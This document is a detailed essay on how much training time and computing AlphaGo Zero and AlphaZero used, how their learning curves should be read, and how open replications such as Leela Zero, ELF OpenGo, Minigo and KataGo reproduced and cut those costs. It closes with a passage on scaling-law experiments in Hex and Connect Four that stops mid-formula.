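AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days. It played 4.9 million games against itself, and DeepMind trained it for 700,000 steps, each on a batch of 2,048 positions. After 36 hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol. If it played at a steady rate, it had by then played about 2.5 million games, roughly fifty times as many as Lee is thought to have played in his life.

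After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played a formal match against AlphaGo Lee under the conditions used in Seoul, with two hours of thinking time per player. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with 4 TPUs, and AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 TPUs spread over many machines. AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. A program that wins 97 per cent of its games has about a 5 per cent chance of winning 100 in a row, so it was probably at least 600 Elo points ahead. Silver had given even odds that self-play alone would match the earlier program.

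The paper contrasts the 36 hours AlphaGo Zero took to surpass AlphaGo Lee with the "several months" that AlphaGo Lee had trained, but the two programs also had different network designs. AlphaGo Zero used residual blocks, groups of layers with a shortcut around them that makes deep networks easier to train, and it combined the policy and value networks into one. To measure the effect of the design alone, the team trained four networks on the same 2 million self-play games, one for each combination of the old and new features, and ran each with AlphaGo Zero's search. The residual design added over 600 Elo points, and combining the networks added about 600 more.

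The network design therefore mattered a great deal, as did the new training algorithm, which Google DeepMind credited most. The experiment can't separate the two effects completely, because all four networks learned from games that the finished AlphaGo Zero had played. A weaker network playing against itself would have produced worse games to learn from.

The second run used a network twice as deep, with 40 residual blocks, and lasted about 40 days. It generated 29 million games and took 3.1 million training steps. The finished program was rated 5,185, which was 327 points above AlphaGo Master and 1,446 above AlphaGo Lee.

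### The network trained on human games

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design on human games from KGS for three days. It was stronger at first because it could copy good moves while AlphaGo Zero was still playing at random. But AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within 24 hours of starting to train.

AlphaGo Zero did this while remaining worse than the human-trained network at predicting human moves. On professional games that neither network had trained on, the human-trained network correctly predicted 54.3 per cent of moves, and AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0 per cent after its three-day run. The larger network from the 40-day run predicted 51.3 per cent.

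These figures would have misled anyone who used prediction accuracy to forecast strength. In 2015, small gains in accuracy had brought large gains in strength, because a network that learns from good players improves by copying them more closely. That connection did not hold for self-play, because the test counts AlphaGo Zero's preferred move as an error even when it is better than the professional's.

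The results for predicting the winner are less clear. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was better at this too, but their table of errors shows the opposite. On professional games, the human-trained network had a mean squared error of 0.207, compared with 0.177 for AlphaGo Zero's network. Lower is better, and a network that always called the game even would score 0.25.

Human data could also have produced a stronger program than the human-trained network. To keep the network from memorising results, the team weighted errors in predicting the winner at only a hundredth of errors in predicting moves, and they did not train it further through self-play. Comparing AlphaGo Zero with AlphaGo Master is a closer test of whether human games help, because Master started from human data and then used AlphaGo Zero's training algorithm. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, although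 Master's handcrafted features and rollouts may explain part of that gap.

### AlphaZero's hours

AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps in each game, on batches of 4,096 positions. 5,000 first-generation TPUs generated the self-play games, and 64 second-generation TPUs updated the network. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish in chess after 4 hours, Elmo in shogi after less than 2 hours, and AlphaGo Lee in Go after 8 hours. The full runs took 9 hours in chess, 12 in shogi and 34 in Go.

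The hours AlphaZero needed to overtake each champion program depended on that program's strength, so they don't rank the games by difficulty. Shogi is more complex than chess, yet AlphaZero overtook the shogi champion in half the time it needed for the chess champion. Chess programs had improved for twenty years after passing the best humans, while shogi programs had only just passed them. In Go, the opponent was a program from March 2016 that DeepMind had already surpassed.

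How much training AlphaZero needed to overtake Stockfish and Elmo also depends on the time allowed per move. DeepMind calculated the curves from games with one second per move, and AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish or Elmo did. With a minute per move, it would probably have overtaken them earlier in training.

Silver and colleagues updated these figures in their 2018 *Science* paper. For chess and shogi, they gave the same numbers of steps and nearly the same hours as before. In Go, AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 30 hours instead of 8, but after only 74,000 steps instead of 165,000. The full Go run took 13 days instead of 34 hours.

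AlphaZero learned Go almost four times more slowly in the 2018 paper than in the 2017 paper when measured in hours, but more than twice as fast when measured in training steps. DeepMind had cut the number of TPUs updating the network from 64 to 16 while still using 5,000 to play the games. With more time between updates, the program could play several times as many games for each step. The 2017 paper had named exploration noise as the only setting that differed between chess, shogi and Go, and the 2018 paper added the learning rate schedule, which sets how far each step changes the weights.

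The longer run made little difference to the final result. AlphaZero won 61 per cent of its games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero in 2018, compared with 60 per cent in 2017. The thinking times had also changed, and the 2017 figure came from 100 games, so a modest gain could have gone undetected.

### From hours to chip-hours

Four hours on 5,000 TPUs is 20,000 TPU-hours, or about 2.3 years on one TPU. The same self-play would have taken almost seven months on a single four-TPU machine, the kind used in the matches.

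| Program and run | Opponent overtaken | Hours | Training steps | Self-play chip-hours | Years on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish | 4 | 300,000 | 20,000 | 2.3 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo | About 2 | 110,000 | About 10,000 | 1.1 |
| AlphaZero, Go (2017) | AlphaGo Lee | 8 | 165,000 | 40,000 | 4.6 |
| AlphaZero, Go (2018) | AlphaGo Lee | 30 | 74,000 | 150,000 | 17 |
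| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | AlphaGo Lee | 36 | About 350,000 | 41,000–54,000 (estimate) | 5–6 |

The last row is an estimate because Silver and colleagues did not report how many chips generated AlphaGo Zero's games. They did report that the program searched for about 0.4 seconds per move. At 150 to 200 moves per game, 4.9 million games would take 82,000 to 109,000 hours of searching. The program overtook AlphaGo Lee halfway through.

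The estimate assumes that each search ran on one chip, which AlphaZero's published figures support. Its chess run used 45,000 chip-hours for 44 million games, or 3.7 chip-seconds per game. At 40 milliseconds per move, that is enough for about 92 moves, counting both sides, which is a plausible length for a game that ends when one side resigns. AlphaGo Zero also ran about 4,000 simulations per second in self-play, the same speed as AlphaZero in Go.

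On this estimate, AlphaGo Zero's 36 hours of training and AlphaZero's 8 hours in Go used about the same amount of computing. AlphaZero's time was shorter mainly because DeepMind used three to four times as many chips.

Self-play games can run at the same time, so adding chips shortens training without changing how many games the program has to play. The number of hours therefore depends largely on how many chips the developers use. Adding chips can't shorten training indefinitely, because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. But AlphaZero made about 22 steps per second in chess, so its run could still be very short.

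Press reports on AlphaGo Zero left out the chips used to train it. Nautilus wrote that the program needed "just three days" to invent strategies that human players had not found in several thousand years. Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* gave the 36 hours of training and the 4.9 million games of self-play. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported that the program had learned from "a million random moves". This greatly understates its experience, since it played millions of whole games and only the earliest were random.

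AlphaZero needed far more games than any human player to become strong, and it was fast because it could play them in parallel. It played about 20 million games of chess in four hours, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 5,000 years. Comparing days of training with centuries of human play therefore makes the program look like a quicker learner than it was.

The training times also surprised people who followed the subject closely. One reader in the online discussion *Alpha Go Zero comments* remembered Hassabis saying, during the Lee Sedol match, that he would like to try learning without human games. The reader had assumed that training on human games took about a month, and guessed that learning from scratch would take "anywhere from three months to years" to reach the same level. "Years" would have been about right for a single chip. The guess was wrong because the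 reader assumed a fixed amount of computing, when DeepMind could use more chips.

### The shape of the curves

Both programs' ratings rise steeply at first and then more slowly. In chess, AlphaZero went from random play to surpassing Stockfish in its first 300,000 training steps, a gain of roughly 3,000 rating points or more. After 400,000 more steps, it led Stockfish by only about 100 points in a match played at one minute per move. Neither the different speeds of the two tests nor the frequent draws, which shrink the second figure, can explain so large a slowdown.

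In shogi, AlphaZero overtook Elmo at step 110,000 and went on to lead it by about 400 Elo points. Draws are rarer in shogi than in chess, and Elmo may also have been further from perfect play than Stockfish.

The steepness of the early rise also depends on the horizontal axis. A program that gained 500 points every time its training doubled would gain as much between steps 10,000 and 20,000 as between steps 350,000 and 700,000, which takes 35 times as long. Its curve would look like a burst of learning followed by a plateau when plotted against steps, but would be a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of steps. DeepMind plotted AlphaGo Zero's curve against hours and AlphaZero's against steps.

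How much longer AlphaGo Zero trained than AlphaZero depends on the unit of measurement. Silver and colleagues write in a footnote to the 2017 AlphaZero paper that AlphaGo Zero ultimately trained for "100 times this length of time". They seem to mean the 8 hours that AlphaZero needed to overtake AlphaGo Lee, since AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run was 120 times as long. That run was only 19 times as long in training steps, and 9 times as long in positions because its batches were half the size.

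Neither program's curve has a visible jump where it passes the best humans. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero's learning "progressed smoothly", without the oscillations or sudden loss of earlier skills that previous research had led them to expect. AlphaGo Zero tested each new network against the previous best to prevent a worse network from lowering the quality of the training data. AlphaZero trained successfully without this test.

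AlphaGo Zero's rating passed human level without a jump. There was no reason for one, because nothing in self-play depends on how well people play. The program always faces an opponent of about its own strength, and the opponent improves when it does. A program that learns by copying experts would be expected to slow down near human level, because it runs out of better moves to copy. Silver and colleagues gave this as a reason to do without human data.

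A program's play can change greatly even when its rating curve is smooth. After 3 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused on capturing stones, like a human beginner. After 19 hours its play showed the basics of life and death and of territory, and after 70 hours it played balanced games with several battles at once.

### What the first tenth of a run could have shown

About 7 hours into its three-day run, a tenth of the way through, AlphaGo Zero had improved enormously since its first random games but was probably still weaker than the network trained on human games. Its corner play would not have impressed a Go player either, because even after 10 hours it favoured a weak corner move. An observer could reasonably have forecast continued improvement, but a 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee two and a half days later was much harder to foresee.

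Extending AlphaZero's average rate of improvement in chess, from the start of training until it overtook Stockfish, would have predicted a rating of nearly 8,000 by the end of the run. Its actual rating stayed under 3,500.

A forecaster who expected the curve to flatten would still have had to guess at what level. A simple model of a curve that flattens is

R = C(1 − e^(−t/τ)),

where R is the rating, C is the ceiling it approaches, t is the number of training steps and τ sets how quickly the gains shrink. Take two programs that both start by gaining 30 points per 1,000 steps, one with a ceiling of 3,500 and the other with a ceiling of 5,000. After 70,000 steps, a tenth of the run, their ratings are about 1,580 and 1,715. By step 700,000 they are more than 1,400 points apart. If the program with the higher ceiling had started 10 per cent more slowly, the two ratings at step 70,000 would have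 been almost identical.

Real curves are harder to extend than this because researchers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of the network's updates, during the run. Large updates speed up early learning but can stop the network from settling on precise values. AlphaGo Zero's learning rate fell to a tenth of its initial value after 400,000 steps and to a hundredth after 600,000. If the steps came at an even pace, the first cut came about 41 hours into the three-day run, after the program had overtaken AlphaGo Lee. Someone who had seen only the first tenth of the run would have had no data on how the program responded to smaller updates.

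How much an observer can predict from the first tenth of a run also depends on the opponent. In the 2018 Go run, AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee at step 74,000, just after the first tenth ended, so an observer could have predicted this almost to the hour. In chess, AlphaZero at the same stage was still more than 200,000 steps from overtaking Stockfish. Knowing how strong the best engines were and how close they might be to perfect play would have helped a chess forecaster more than the curve.

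A completed run is a much better guide to how a new run will end than the new run's early results are. Silver and colleagues report in the 2018 paper that all their independent runs of AlphaZero reached similar performance, so after the first run in a game, DeepMind could predict the next with some confidence. It could predict the 40-day AlphaGo Zero run with similar confidence from an earlier three-day run, which had already produced a program that beat AlphaGo Lee. Outsiders had no comparable run to use before October 2017.

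### Work and weaknesses that the curves leave out

The time axis of each curve starts when training begins, so it excludes earlier work such as the tuning of AlphaGo Zero's search, which also benefited AlphaZero. The papers do not report how much computing the team used for this tuning or for versions that failed.

Results in the 2017 AlphaZero paper suggest that the finished method didn't depend on one lucky configuration. Silver and colleagues tried several ways of representing the board, and training worked with many reasonable choices. They also tried a simpler way of encoding moves in chess and shogi, which trained slightly more slowly but gave almost the same final result. These tests don't show how many attempts the team needed to find the method.

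The ratings on the vertical axis also have weaknesses. DeepMind calculated AlphaZero's ratings from games among versions saved during training and one outside opponent for each board game, such as Stockfish for chess. An early version would have lost every game against Stockfish, which shows only that it was much weaker. Its rating therefore depends on its results against slightly stronger and slightly weaker versions of AlphaZero, so games between versions determine much of the height of the steep early rise.

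Ratings at the top of the scale are harder to check in Go than in chess. AlphaGo Zero's final rating of 5,185 takes account of the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, but both men played older versions of AlphaGo. The 1,446 points between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero come entirely from games between DeepMind's own programs. *Truth from Zero* (2017), a blog post about the AlphaZero results, calculated that AlphaGo Zero was over 1,500 points above the best human players. Taken literally, that lead would mean the best human wins about one game in 5,600, which nobody could check by playing.

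According to the same post, AlphaZero was over 1,500 points ahead of the best humans in shogi but less than 700 ahead in chess, and the results in Go and shogi were the greater achievements. That ranking relies on a rating point meaning the same in every game, but because of the draws in top-level chess, a smaller lead in points there can reflect a similar gain in skill. The human shogi rating also comes from a separate list, and ratings from two lists are comparable only if enough games link the players on them.

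The points at which AlphaZero overtook Stockfish and Elmo are more reliable than its exact ratings. Other programmers had developed Stockfish and Elmo, so those programs were unlikely to share AlphaZero's weaknesses. In Go, AlphaGo Lee was also a DeepMind program that had learned from self-play, and the curve would not have shown a weakness common to both programs.

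## Open replications of the self-play method

DeepMind published papers about AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero but released neither the programs nor their trained networks. Anyone who wanted to check the training curves had to train from random play and guess the details that the papers left out. Tian, who had built the Go program darkforest at Facebook, was reproducing AlphaZero there. In *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, he summed up what DeepMind had provided as "Impressive Results, No code, No model". A group using Google's computers, a programmer at a trading firm and volunteers also attempted replications.

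### Leela Zero

Gian-Carlo Pascutto's open-source Go program Leela Zero followed the AlphaGo Zero paper closely. Its developers estimated on the project page that recomputing AlphaGo Zero's weights would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware. The project therefore divided the work among volunteers, whose computers generated self-play games in the background and uploaded them to a central server. A copy of the project page on Ecosyste.ms links the estimate to a mailing-list message from October 2017, the month the paper appeared.

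Tian's estimate was far lower, at 15.5 years for one graphics processor (GPU) to generate the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. The Leela Zero developers may have meant the 40-day run instead, which had six times as many games and a network twice as deep. Tian's figure also works out to 100 seconds per game, close to the speed of DeepMind's TPUs, and a home graphics card would have been slower. Even so, the estimates available in 2017 of the computing time needed for a replication differed by a factor of a hundred.

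Leela Zero became superhuman, but its training went on for years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu's 2019 paper on his own program KataGo, reports that bugs slowed the first 10 to 15 per cent of Leela Zero's run.

### ELF OpenGo

Facebook's replication, ELF OpenGo, used far more hardware. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a main run with 2,000 V100 GPUs playing games and eight more training the network. The run lasted 16 days and produced about 20 million games, and the team judged the program superhuman after nine days.

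The results against people come from an earlier prototype, which in 2018 won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, two of them in the top five. The prototype had 50 seconds per move and the professionals had no time limit. It also beat Leela Zero, then the strongest open-source program, 980–18. Nobody could repeat the prototype's training run exactly because the team had changed the code during it. The main run was repeatable, and its final version was about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype.

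DeepMind had reported that AlphaGo Zero's learning progressed smoothly, but ELF OpenGo's strength went up and down during training. Tian and colleagues tested versions from the main run against the prototype and two weaker predecessors. Win rates rose over the run as a whole but varied widely from one version to the next, even against the weakest opponent, and lowering the learning rate did not help. The final version won about 60 per cent of its games against the prototype, a lead of 70 points. The version with the 150-point lead came about 200,000 training steps earlier.

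The self-play Elo curve did not show these swings because the team calculated it from games between consecutive versions. If each version beats the previous one in 60 per cent of games, ten steps add up to about 700 points, even if the last version beats the first in only 90 per cent of games, a gap of about 380 points. A rating based on games among all the sampled versions showed a decline between steps 300,000 and 400,000 that did not appear in the self-play curve. DeepMind's curves may look smooth partly because of how DeepMind measured them.

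Tian and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of a system to measure its effect:

- **Exploration constant.** This number sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried, and neither the AlphaGo Zero paper nor the AlphaZero paper gave its value. Of 0.5, 1.5 and 5, the middle value was clearly the best in short training runs.
- **Testing new networks.** The team trained two small networks for 12 hours, one with AlphaGo Zero's test of each new version and one without it, as in AlphaZero. The network without the test won 100–0. On Facebook's hardware, dropping the test and the waiting it caused produced games more than five times as fast.
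- **Search length.** Doubling the number of simulations per move added about 200 points to the finished program. With White, the side with the longer search won 80 to 90 per cent of games. With Black it won 55 to 75 per cent, and the advantage almost disappeared in the longest searches.

A fourth result came about when the team mistakenly gave errors in predicting moves only 1/362 of their normal weight in training. The program still reached amateur dan level but then hardly improved, which suggests that a good value estimate doesn't take a Go program very far without good move suggestions.

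### Minigo's bugs and restarts

Minigo was an independent project by Go enthusiasts who used computing resources from Google. They wanted to reproduce DeepMind's papers as faithfully as possible and stated that building the strongest program was not a goal. Their public log, *Results*, covers a long series of runs starting in November 2017.

The first run, on a small 9-by-9 board, reached a reasonable amateur level in two weeks. The team later found that it had wrongly implemented batch normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network in a stable range. They were shocked at how well the program had learned with code that was "absolutely wrong". Success on the small board was therefore weak evidence that the code would work on the full one.

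The errors affected training on the full board. During the second run, the team found more faults in the batch normalization and a learning-rate schedule that was wrong by a factor of ten. They stopped the third run after discovering that a data-handling bug had left the network training on what was effectively noise. In spring 2018, another run improved dramatically after a cut in the learning rate, then lost almost all of the gain. Its value network ended up worse than chance on new positions. The team restarted twice from an earlier version.

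By July 2018 Minigo had about 600 TPUs and could finish a full run of 700,000 steps in two weeks. The resulting program beat every professional who tried it, but lost to the best Leela Zero network. The next run played 22 million games and levelled off at about the same strength, so the replication was still missing something even though the team had matched the published method as closely as they could.

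The missing detail was the value that the search gives a move it has not yet tried. The AlphaGo Zero paper set this value to 0, which means an even position if results run from −1 to 1, as in Minigo, but a loss if they run from 0 to 1. Go programmers had argued about which meaning applied, even after one of the paper's main authors replied to them. Minigo usually gave an untried move the value of the position before it. One run that instead used 0, meaning an even position, was so unstable that the team stopped it after three days.

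Partway through the fourteenth version, the developers learned from a Leela Chess Zero forum that AlphaGo Zero had treated untried moves as losses. After they made the same change, the program became much stronger. It beat the last network Leela Zero produced before it began using games from ELF OpenGo.

*Minigo* (2019), a workshop paper on the project, reports that ten days of training on 800 TPUs produced a program as strong as Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The ten days don't include the roughly one year the team spent working out how to do it.

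### Leela Chess Zero's restarts

Leela Chess Zero, which later competed with Stockfish for the TCEC title, also depended on volunteers. According to Leela Chess Zero (2018), the project had 500 or 600 contributors at times, but the number fell to about 150. Two large contributors, one or both with as many as 100 V100 GPUs, had supplied one or two million games a day before they left. The project's computing power therefore rose and fell for reasons unrelated to the self-play method.

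The developers also had to guess DeepMind's settings. In a forum discussion, *Something goes wrong with lc0 since yesterday?*, a new network from the run called test10 was reported to be about 400 points weaker than an earlier, smaller one. One participant explained that test10 copied what people believed was DeepMind's schedule, with only two large cuts in the learning rate, and that the first cut had not happened yet. A mid-run rating like this is a poor guide to final strength.

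In August 2018, Leela Chess Zero restarted training from random play with a run called test20 (*Training run reset*, 2018). The developers had fixed two bugs, one of which had kept the network from using the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. Chess players can claim a draw when that count reaches 50 for each side. They also raised the exploration constant to 5, the value from DeepMind's first AlphaGo paper.

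In the restarted run, Leela Chess Zero's developers expected the network's error in predicting results to drop suddenly, but it jumped up. They suspended test20 on 16 November 2018 and continued with test30, which they described as "test10 without the bugs". On the Leela Chess Zero blog they concluded that the high exploration constant "had never really worked". ELF OpenGo's experiments in Go had also shown that a value of 5 was too high.

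*Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, a 2019 study of the project, dates Leela's first win over a grandmaster to April 2018. That date is doubtful because the headline of its source, Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero*, suggests that Tang won the match. The study also notes that Leela's developers could test their program against strong conventional engines, whereas Go had no comparable benchmark outside DeepMind.

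### Late learning of ladders

In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening capture on every move. A single stone on the far side can decide whether the chase succeeds. Beginners grasp ladders after a few examples, but DeepMind noticed that AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

Tian and colleagues tested ELF OpenGo on 100 ladder positions from the prototype's online games. It improved at ladders while the learning rate stayed constant, got worse after each cut in the rate, and then recovered. It still made mistakes at the end of training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move reduced these mistakes but did not eliminate them. The team suspected that convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points, do not suit a pattern that crosses the whole board, and that the program memorised particular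 cases instead.

Minigo's results suggest that the search matters too. Its earlier versions, including some that beat professionals, misread ladders. The fourteenth version was the first to read them consistently, after the change in how the search valued untried moves. The search now treated those moves as losses, so it followed one line deeply before trying others, as reading a ladder requires. The Minigo team had at first thought this behaviour was a fault.

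The weakness also distorted Minigo's ratings. On a server for Go programs, its results depended largely on whether the opponent could read ladders. The team wondered whether the fourteenth version was stronger than the twelfth or was only winning through ladders, until the fourteenth also did well against outside programs.

### How KataGo cut the cost

David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, began KataGo as a personal project, according to the firm's blog post *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. KataGo started from random play and used no human games. In June 2019 it surpassed the final version of ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on at most 28 V100 GPUs. It won between 239 and 254 games in each of three 400-game matches, a lead of roughly 70 to 95 Elo points.

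ELF OpenGo needed about 74 GPU-years, and KataGo needed 1.4. Both used V100s, so the fifty-fold reduction did not come from newer chips. To measure how much each of KataGo's changes to the method contributed, Wu removed them one at a time in training runs of about two days and calculated how much longer KataGo would take to reach the same strength without each one.

Varying the search length made KataGo's training 1.37 times as fast. Learning to predict the winner takes many games, because each game has only one result, but learning to choose moves takes long searches. AlphaZero used 800 simulations for every move. KataGo at first used up to 600 on a random quarter of moves and up to 100 on the rest, an average of 225, and trained only on the positions with long searches. This let it play more than twice as many games as it could have with 600 simulations on every move.

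**Forced exploration with a corrected target** made KataGo's training 1.25 times as fast. Even with AlphaZero's exploration noise, the search may drop a good but unlikely move if its first simulations score badly. KataGo gave each move it tried at least √(2PN) simulations, where P is the move's probability, including the noise, and N is the total number of simulations. For a move with P = 0.05 in a search of 600 simulations, the minimum was about eight. KataGo then subtracted the extra simulations from the training target unless the move turned out to be good, so that the network did not learn to copy the exploration.

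**Global pooling** made training 1.6 times as fast. It calculates averages and maximums over the whole board and passes them to every point, so the network can use information from distant parts of the board when it evaluates a local position. In a ko fight, for example, the best local move depends on threats elsewhere.

**Predicting the opponent's reply** made training 1.3 times as fast. The network never used this prediction in play, but learning to make it improved the rest of the network. Darkforest had used a similar idea in 2015 when training on human games.

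**Predicting territory and score** made training 1.65 times as fast, the largest gain. AlphaZero learned only who had won each game. KataGo also learned the winning margin and who owned each of the 361 points at the end. If it lost because it had misjudged one corner, the error appeared in its ownership predictions for that corner, while the result alone would not show where the mistake was.

Go-specific inputs and two small shortcuts for finishing games made KataGo's training 1.55 times as fast. The inputs included liberties and ladders, which AlphaGo Zero had left out. KataGo did not have to discover ladders by itself, so its progress with them can't confirm or contradict ELF OpenGo's results.

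These factors multiply to about 9, leaving a factor of more than 5 unexplained. Wu suspected that several changes would have helped more in longer runs, and that differences in infrastructure and implementation also contributed. KataGo also began with a small network and enlarged it in stages, but Wu's experiments did not test the effect of this. By his measure, evaluating a position with the first network took about 1/24 as much computation as with the last.

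### What a forecaster in 2017 would have expected

| Run | Chips | Days | Chip-years | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo, to the final version | 2,000 GPUs | 13–14 | 74 | Superhuman |
| Minigo, 2019 paper | 800 TPUs | 10 | 22 | Level with ELF OpenGo |
| KataGo, June 2019 | Up to 28 GPUs | 19 | 1.4 | Slightly above ELF OpenGo |
| KataGo, 2019–2020 | 28 to 46 GPUs | 157 | About 18 | About 1,000 points above KataGo in June 2019 |

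The close copies used about as much compute as the original. By ELF OpenGo's own comparison, its GPUs ran at roughly half the speed of AlphaGo Zero's TPUs, so its 74 GPU-years were equivalent to about 37 TPU-years. Wu puts AlphaZero's run at 41 TPU-years, or about three days on 5,000 chips, although the full 13-day run in the 2018 paper would come to 178 TPU-years.

It was harder to forecast when a small team could afford a replication. Wu achieved a fifty-fold reduction in cost in June 2019, 18 months after the AlphaZero paper. The obvious forecast, based on cheaper hardware, would have put that reduction in about 2029. If computing per dollar doubled every two years, it would take 5.6 doublings, or more than 11 years.

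DeepMind's figure was an upper limit on the computation needed for superhuman Go. DeepMind had chosen to use as little knowledge of Go as possible, and the KataGo results show that this choice increased the computation required. A forecaster in 2017 could have expected some reduction from using more knowledge of Go, but had little basis for predicting a factor of fifty.

The 1.4 GPU-years cover only the successful run. An earlier run in February 2019 used up to 35 GPUs for a week, or at most 0.7 GPU-years, and Wu also ran many smaller tests.

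Wu rated KataGo as a strong professional after 1.75 days of its 19-day run in June 2019, and as superhuman after 7.5 days, when it was still about 330 points below ELF OpenGo. Those 7.5 days used about 4,600 GPU-hours. KataGo's developers estimate that their next run learned 1.5 to 2 times as efficiently. If that also holds at this level, a run that efficient would need about 2,300 to 3,100 hours on a V100 to become superhuman. At a rental price of a dollar an hour, that would cost about $2,300 to $3,100, compared with about $650,000 for ELF OpenGo. Newer chips need fewer hours.

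Training the strongest possible program still takes a lot of computation. KataGo's 157-day run passed its predecessor within two weeks but used about 18 GPU-years in all. A public run using games contributed by volunteers continued from there and was still improving the program in 2024.

### Outcome, timing and path

Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Minigo and KataGo all reached superhuman strength at Go after starting from random play. *OLIVAW* (2021) applied the method to Othello, a much simpler game, using ordinary computers and free cloud services. These successes may make the method look easier to replicate than it was, because teams that gave up had less reason to publish. The successful projects were not fully independent either. Minigo got a crucial setting from a chess forum, and Leela Zero trained partly on games from ELF OpenGo's networks. Groups with little hardware could also expect slow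 progress. SAI, a version of Leela Zero running at an Italian university, was superhuman on the 9-by-9 board, but its developers expected it to remain quite weak on the full board for many months.

Teams reproduced the timing only when they copied the method closely and had already fixed their bugs. In June 2019 KataGo matched the result of its one-week February run in little more than three days, on slightly less hardware. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* attributes the speedup to major bug fixes and minor optimisations.

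Even within one run, progress was hard to extrapolate. KataGo's strongest network in the 2019–2020 run had a rating of 1,687 after 117 days and 1,690 after 145. The developers then cut the learning rate, and the top rating rose to 1,919 by day 157. During the four flat weeks, an observer could reasonably have concluded that the program was near its limit.

The replications followed AlphaGo Zero's path in some respects. ELF OpenGo also kept getting stronger after it stopped getting better at predicting professionals' moves. The share of moves it predicted correctly levelled off at about 46 per cent by step 125,000, less than a tenth of the way through training. Minigo also trained one version from professional games. It started much stronger than the versions that learned from random play, but never matched the best of them.

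Minigo's openings differed from run to run. Its second run almost always opened on the 3-3 point, close to the corner. A later run went through several styles and ended up preferring the 3-4 point with Black, which produced patterns very different from AlphaGo Zero's. The twelfth version went to the 3-4 point almost immediately and hardly explored one of the approach moves that the earlier run had favoured.

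## Experiments on scaling and on when skills appear

The replications of AlphaZero showed that it is hard to predict the rest of a training run from part of it. Researchers have trained hundreds of programs on simpler board games, changing one thing at a time, such as computing power or network size. DeepMind has also examined a chess network at many points in training to find out when it learned particular ideas.

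### Hex and the cost of a larger board

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used the game Hex because a larger board makes it harder without changing the rules. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped grid, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by having them play each other about 700 million times. The whole experiment took about 600 hours of graphics-card time.

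Jones also had a fixed reference point for his ratings, which Go researchers lack. He assigned a rating of zero to MoHex, a conventional program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9-by-9. His best networks reached the same rating.

For each amount of training compute, Jones took the highest rating that any network had reached. On a board *n* cells wide, these best ratings followed a scaling law, a formula that relates performance to the resources used:

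R = 510 · log₁₀ C − 430n − 4,400.

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. The formula holds between random play and perfect play, and the rating is flat on either side. Ten times as much compute adds 510 points, and each step up in board size subtracts 430. The compute needed for perfect play therefore grows about sevenfold with each step, since 10^(430/510) is about 7.

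On the 9-by-9 board, perfect play (R = 0) requires log₁₀ C = (3,870 + 4,400)/510 = 16.2, or about 1.6 × 10^16 operations. For an 11-by-11 board, larger than any Jones tried, the same calculation gives 17.9, or about 8 × 10^17 operations, 49 times as many. His fastest 9-by-9 network needed nearly three hours on one graphics card, so the law predicts about six days for 11-by-11.

That prediction is less certain than it looks. Jones made a second set of ratings, using only the snapshots' results against one top network, and the law fitted to those ratings implies 93 times as many operations, or nearly twelve days. For a 19-by-19 board, the size used in Go, the two predictions differ by a factor of 25.

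Jones tested this kind of extrapolation by fitting the formula to the small boards alone. The fitted formula predicted the results on larger boards well, and the error fell exponentially with each board he added to the fit. The test was easier than a real forecast, because he chose the form of the equation after seeing the results from every board.

The law also has a threshold. In Jones's fit, a network on the 9-by-9 board plays no better than random until it has used about 4 × 10^12 operations, less than a four-thousandth of what perfect play takes. Jones had wondered whether the best ratings would jump when a network discovered some key insight, but above the threshold they rose smoothly. He thought the lack of jumps might be peculiar to Hex, which has simple rules.

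### Trading training for search

All these ratings came from programs that searched 64 positions per move. Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions on the 9-by-9 board. With ten times as much training, a program needed only about a fifteenth of the search to reach the same strength, down to the point where it did not search ahead at all. For example, if the network stays the same size, a program that needs 512 positions per move could reach the same strength with about 34 after ten times as much training.

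This surprised Jones, who had thought that play needed much less compute than training. His explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the network's play in all of them. Extra training therefore takes far more compute in total, and is worthwhile only for a program that will play very many games.

### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, measured the effects of both network size and compute in two games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop counters into an upright grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five, and every turn ends with the player rotating a quarter of the board. A player has at most 7 moves to choose from in Connect Four and 288 in Pentago. Neumann and Gros trained each size of network six times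 from different random starting weights.

Their laws give the odds between two players. If player *i* trained with compute Cᵢ and player *j* with Cⱼ, the expected score of *i* is

E = 1 / (1 + (Cⱼ/Cᵢ)^α).

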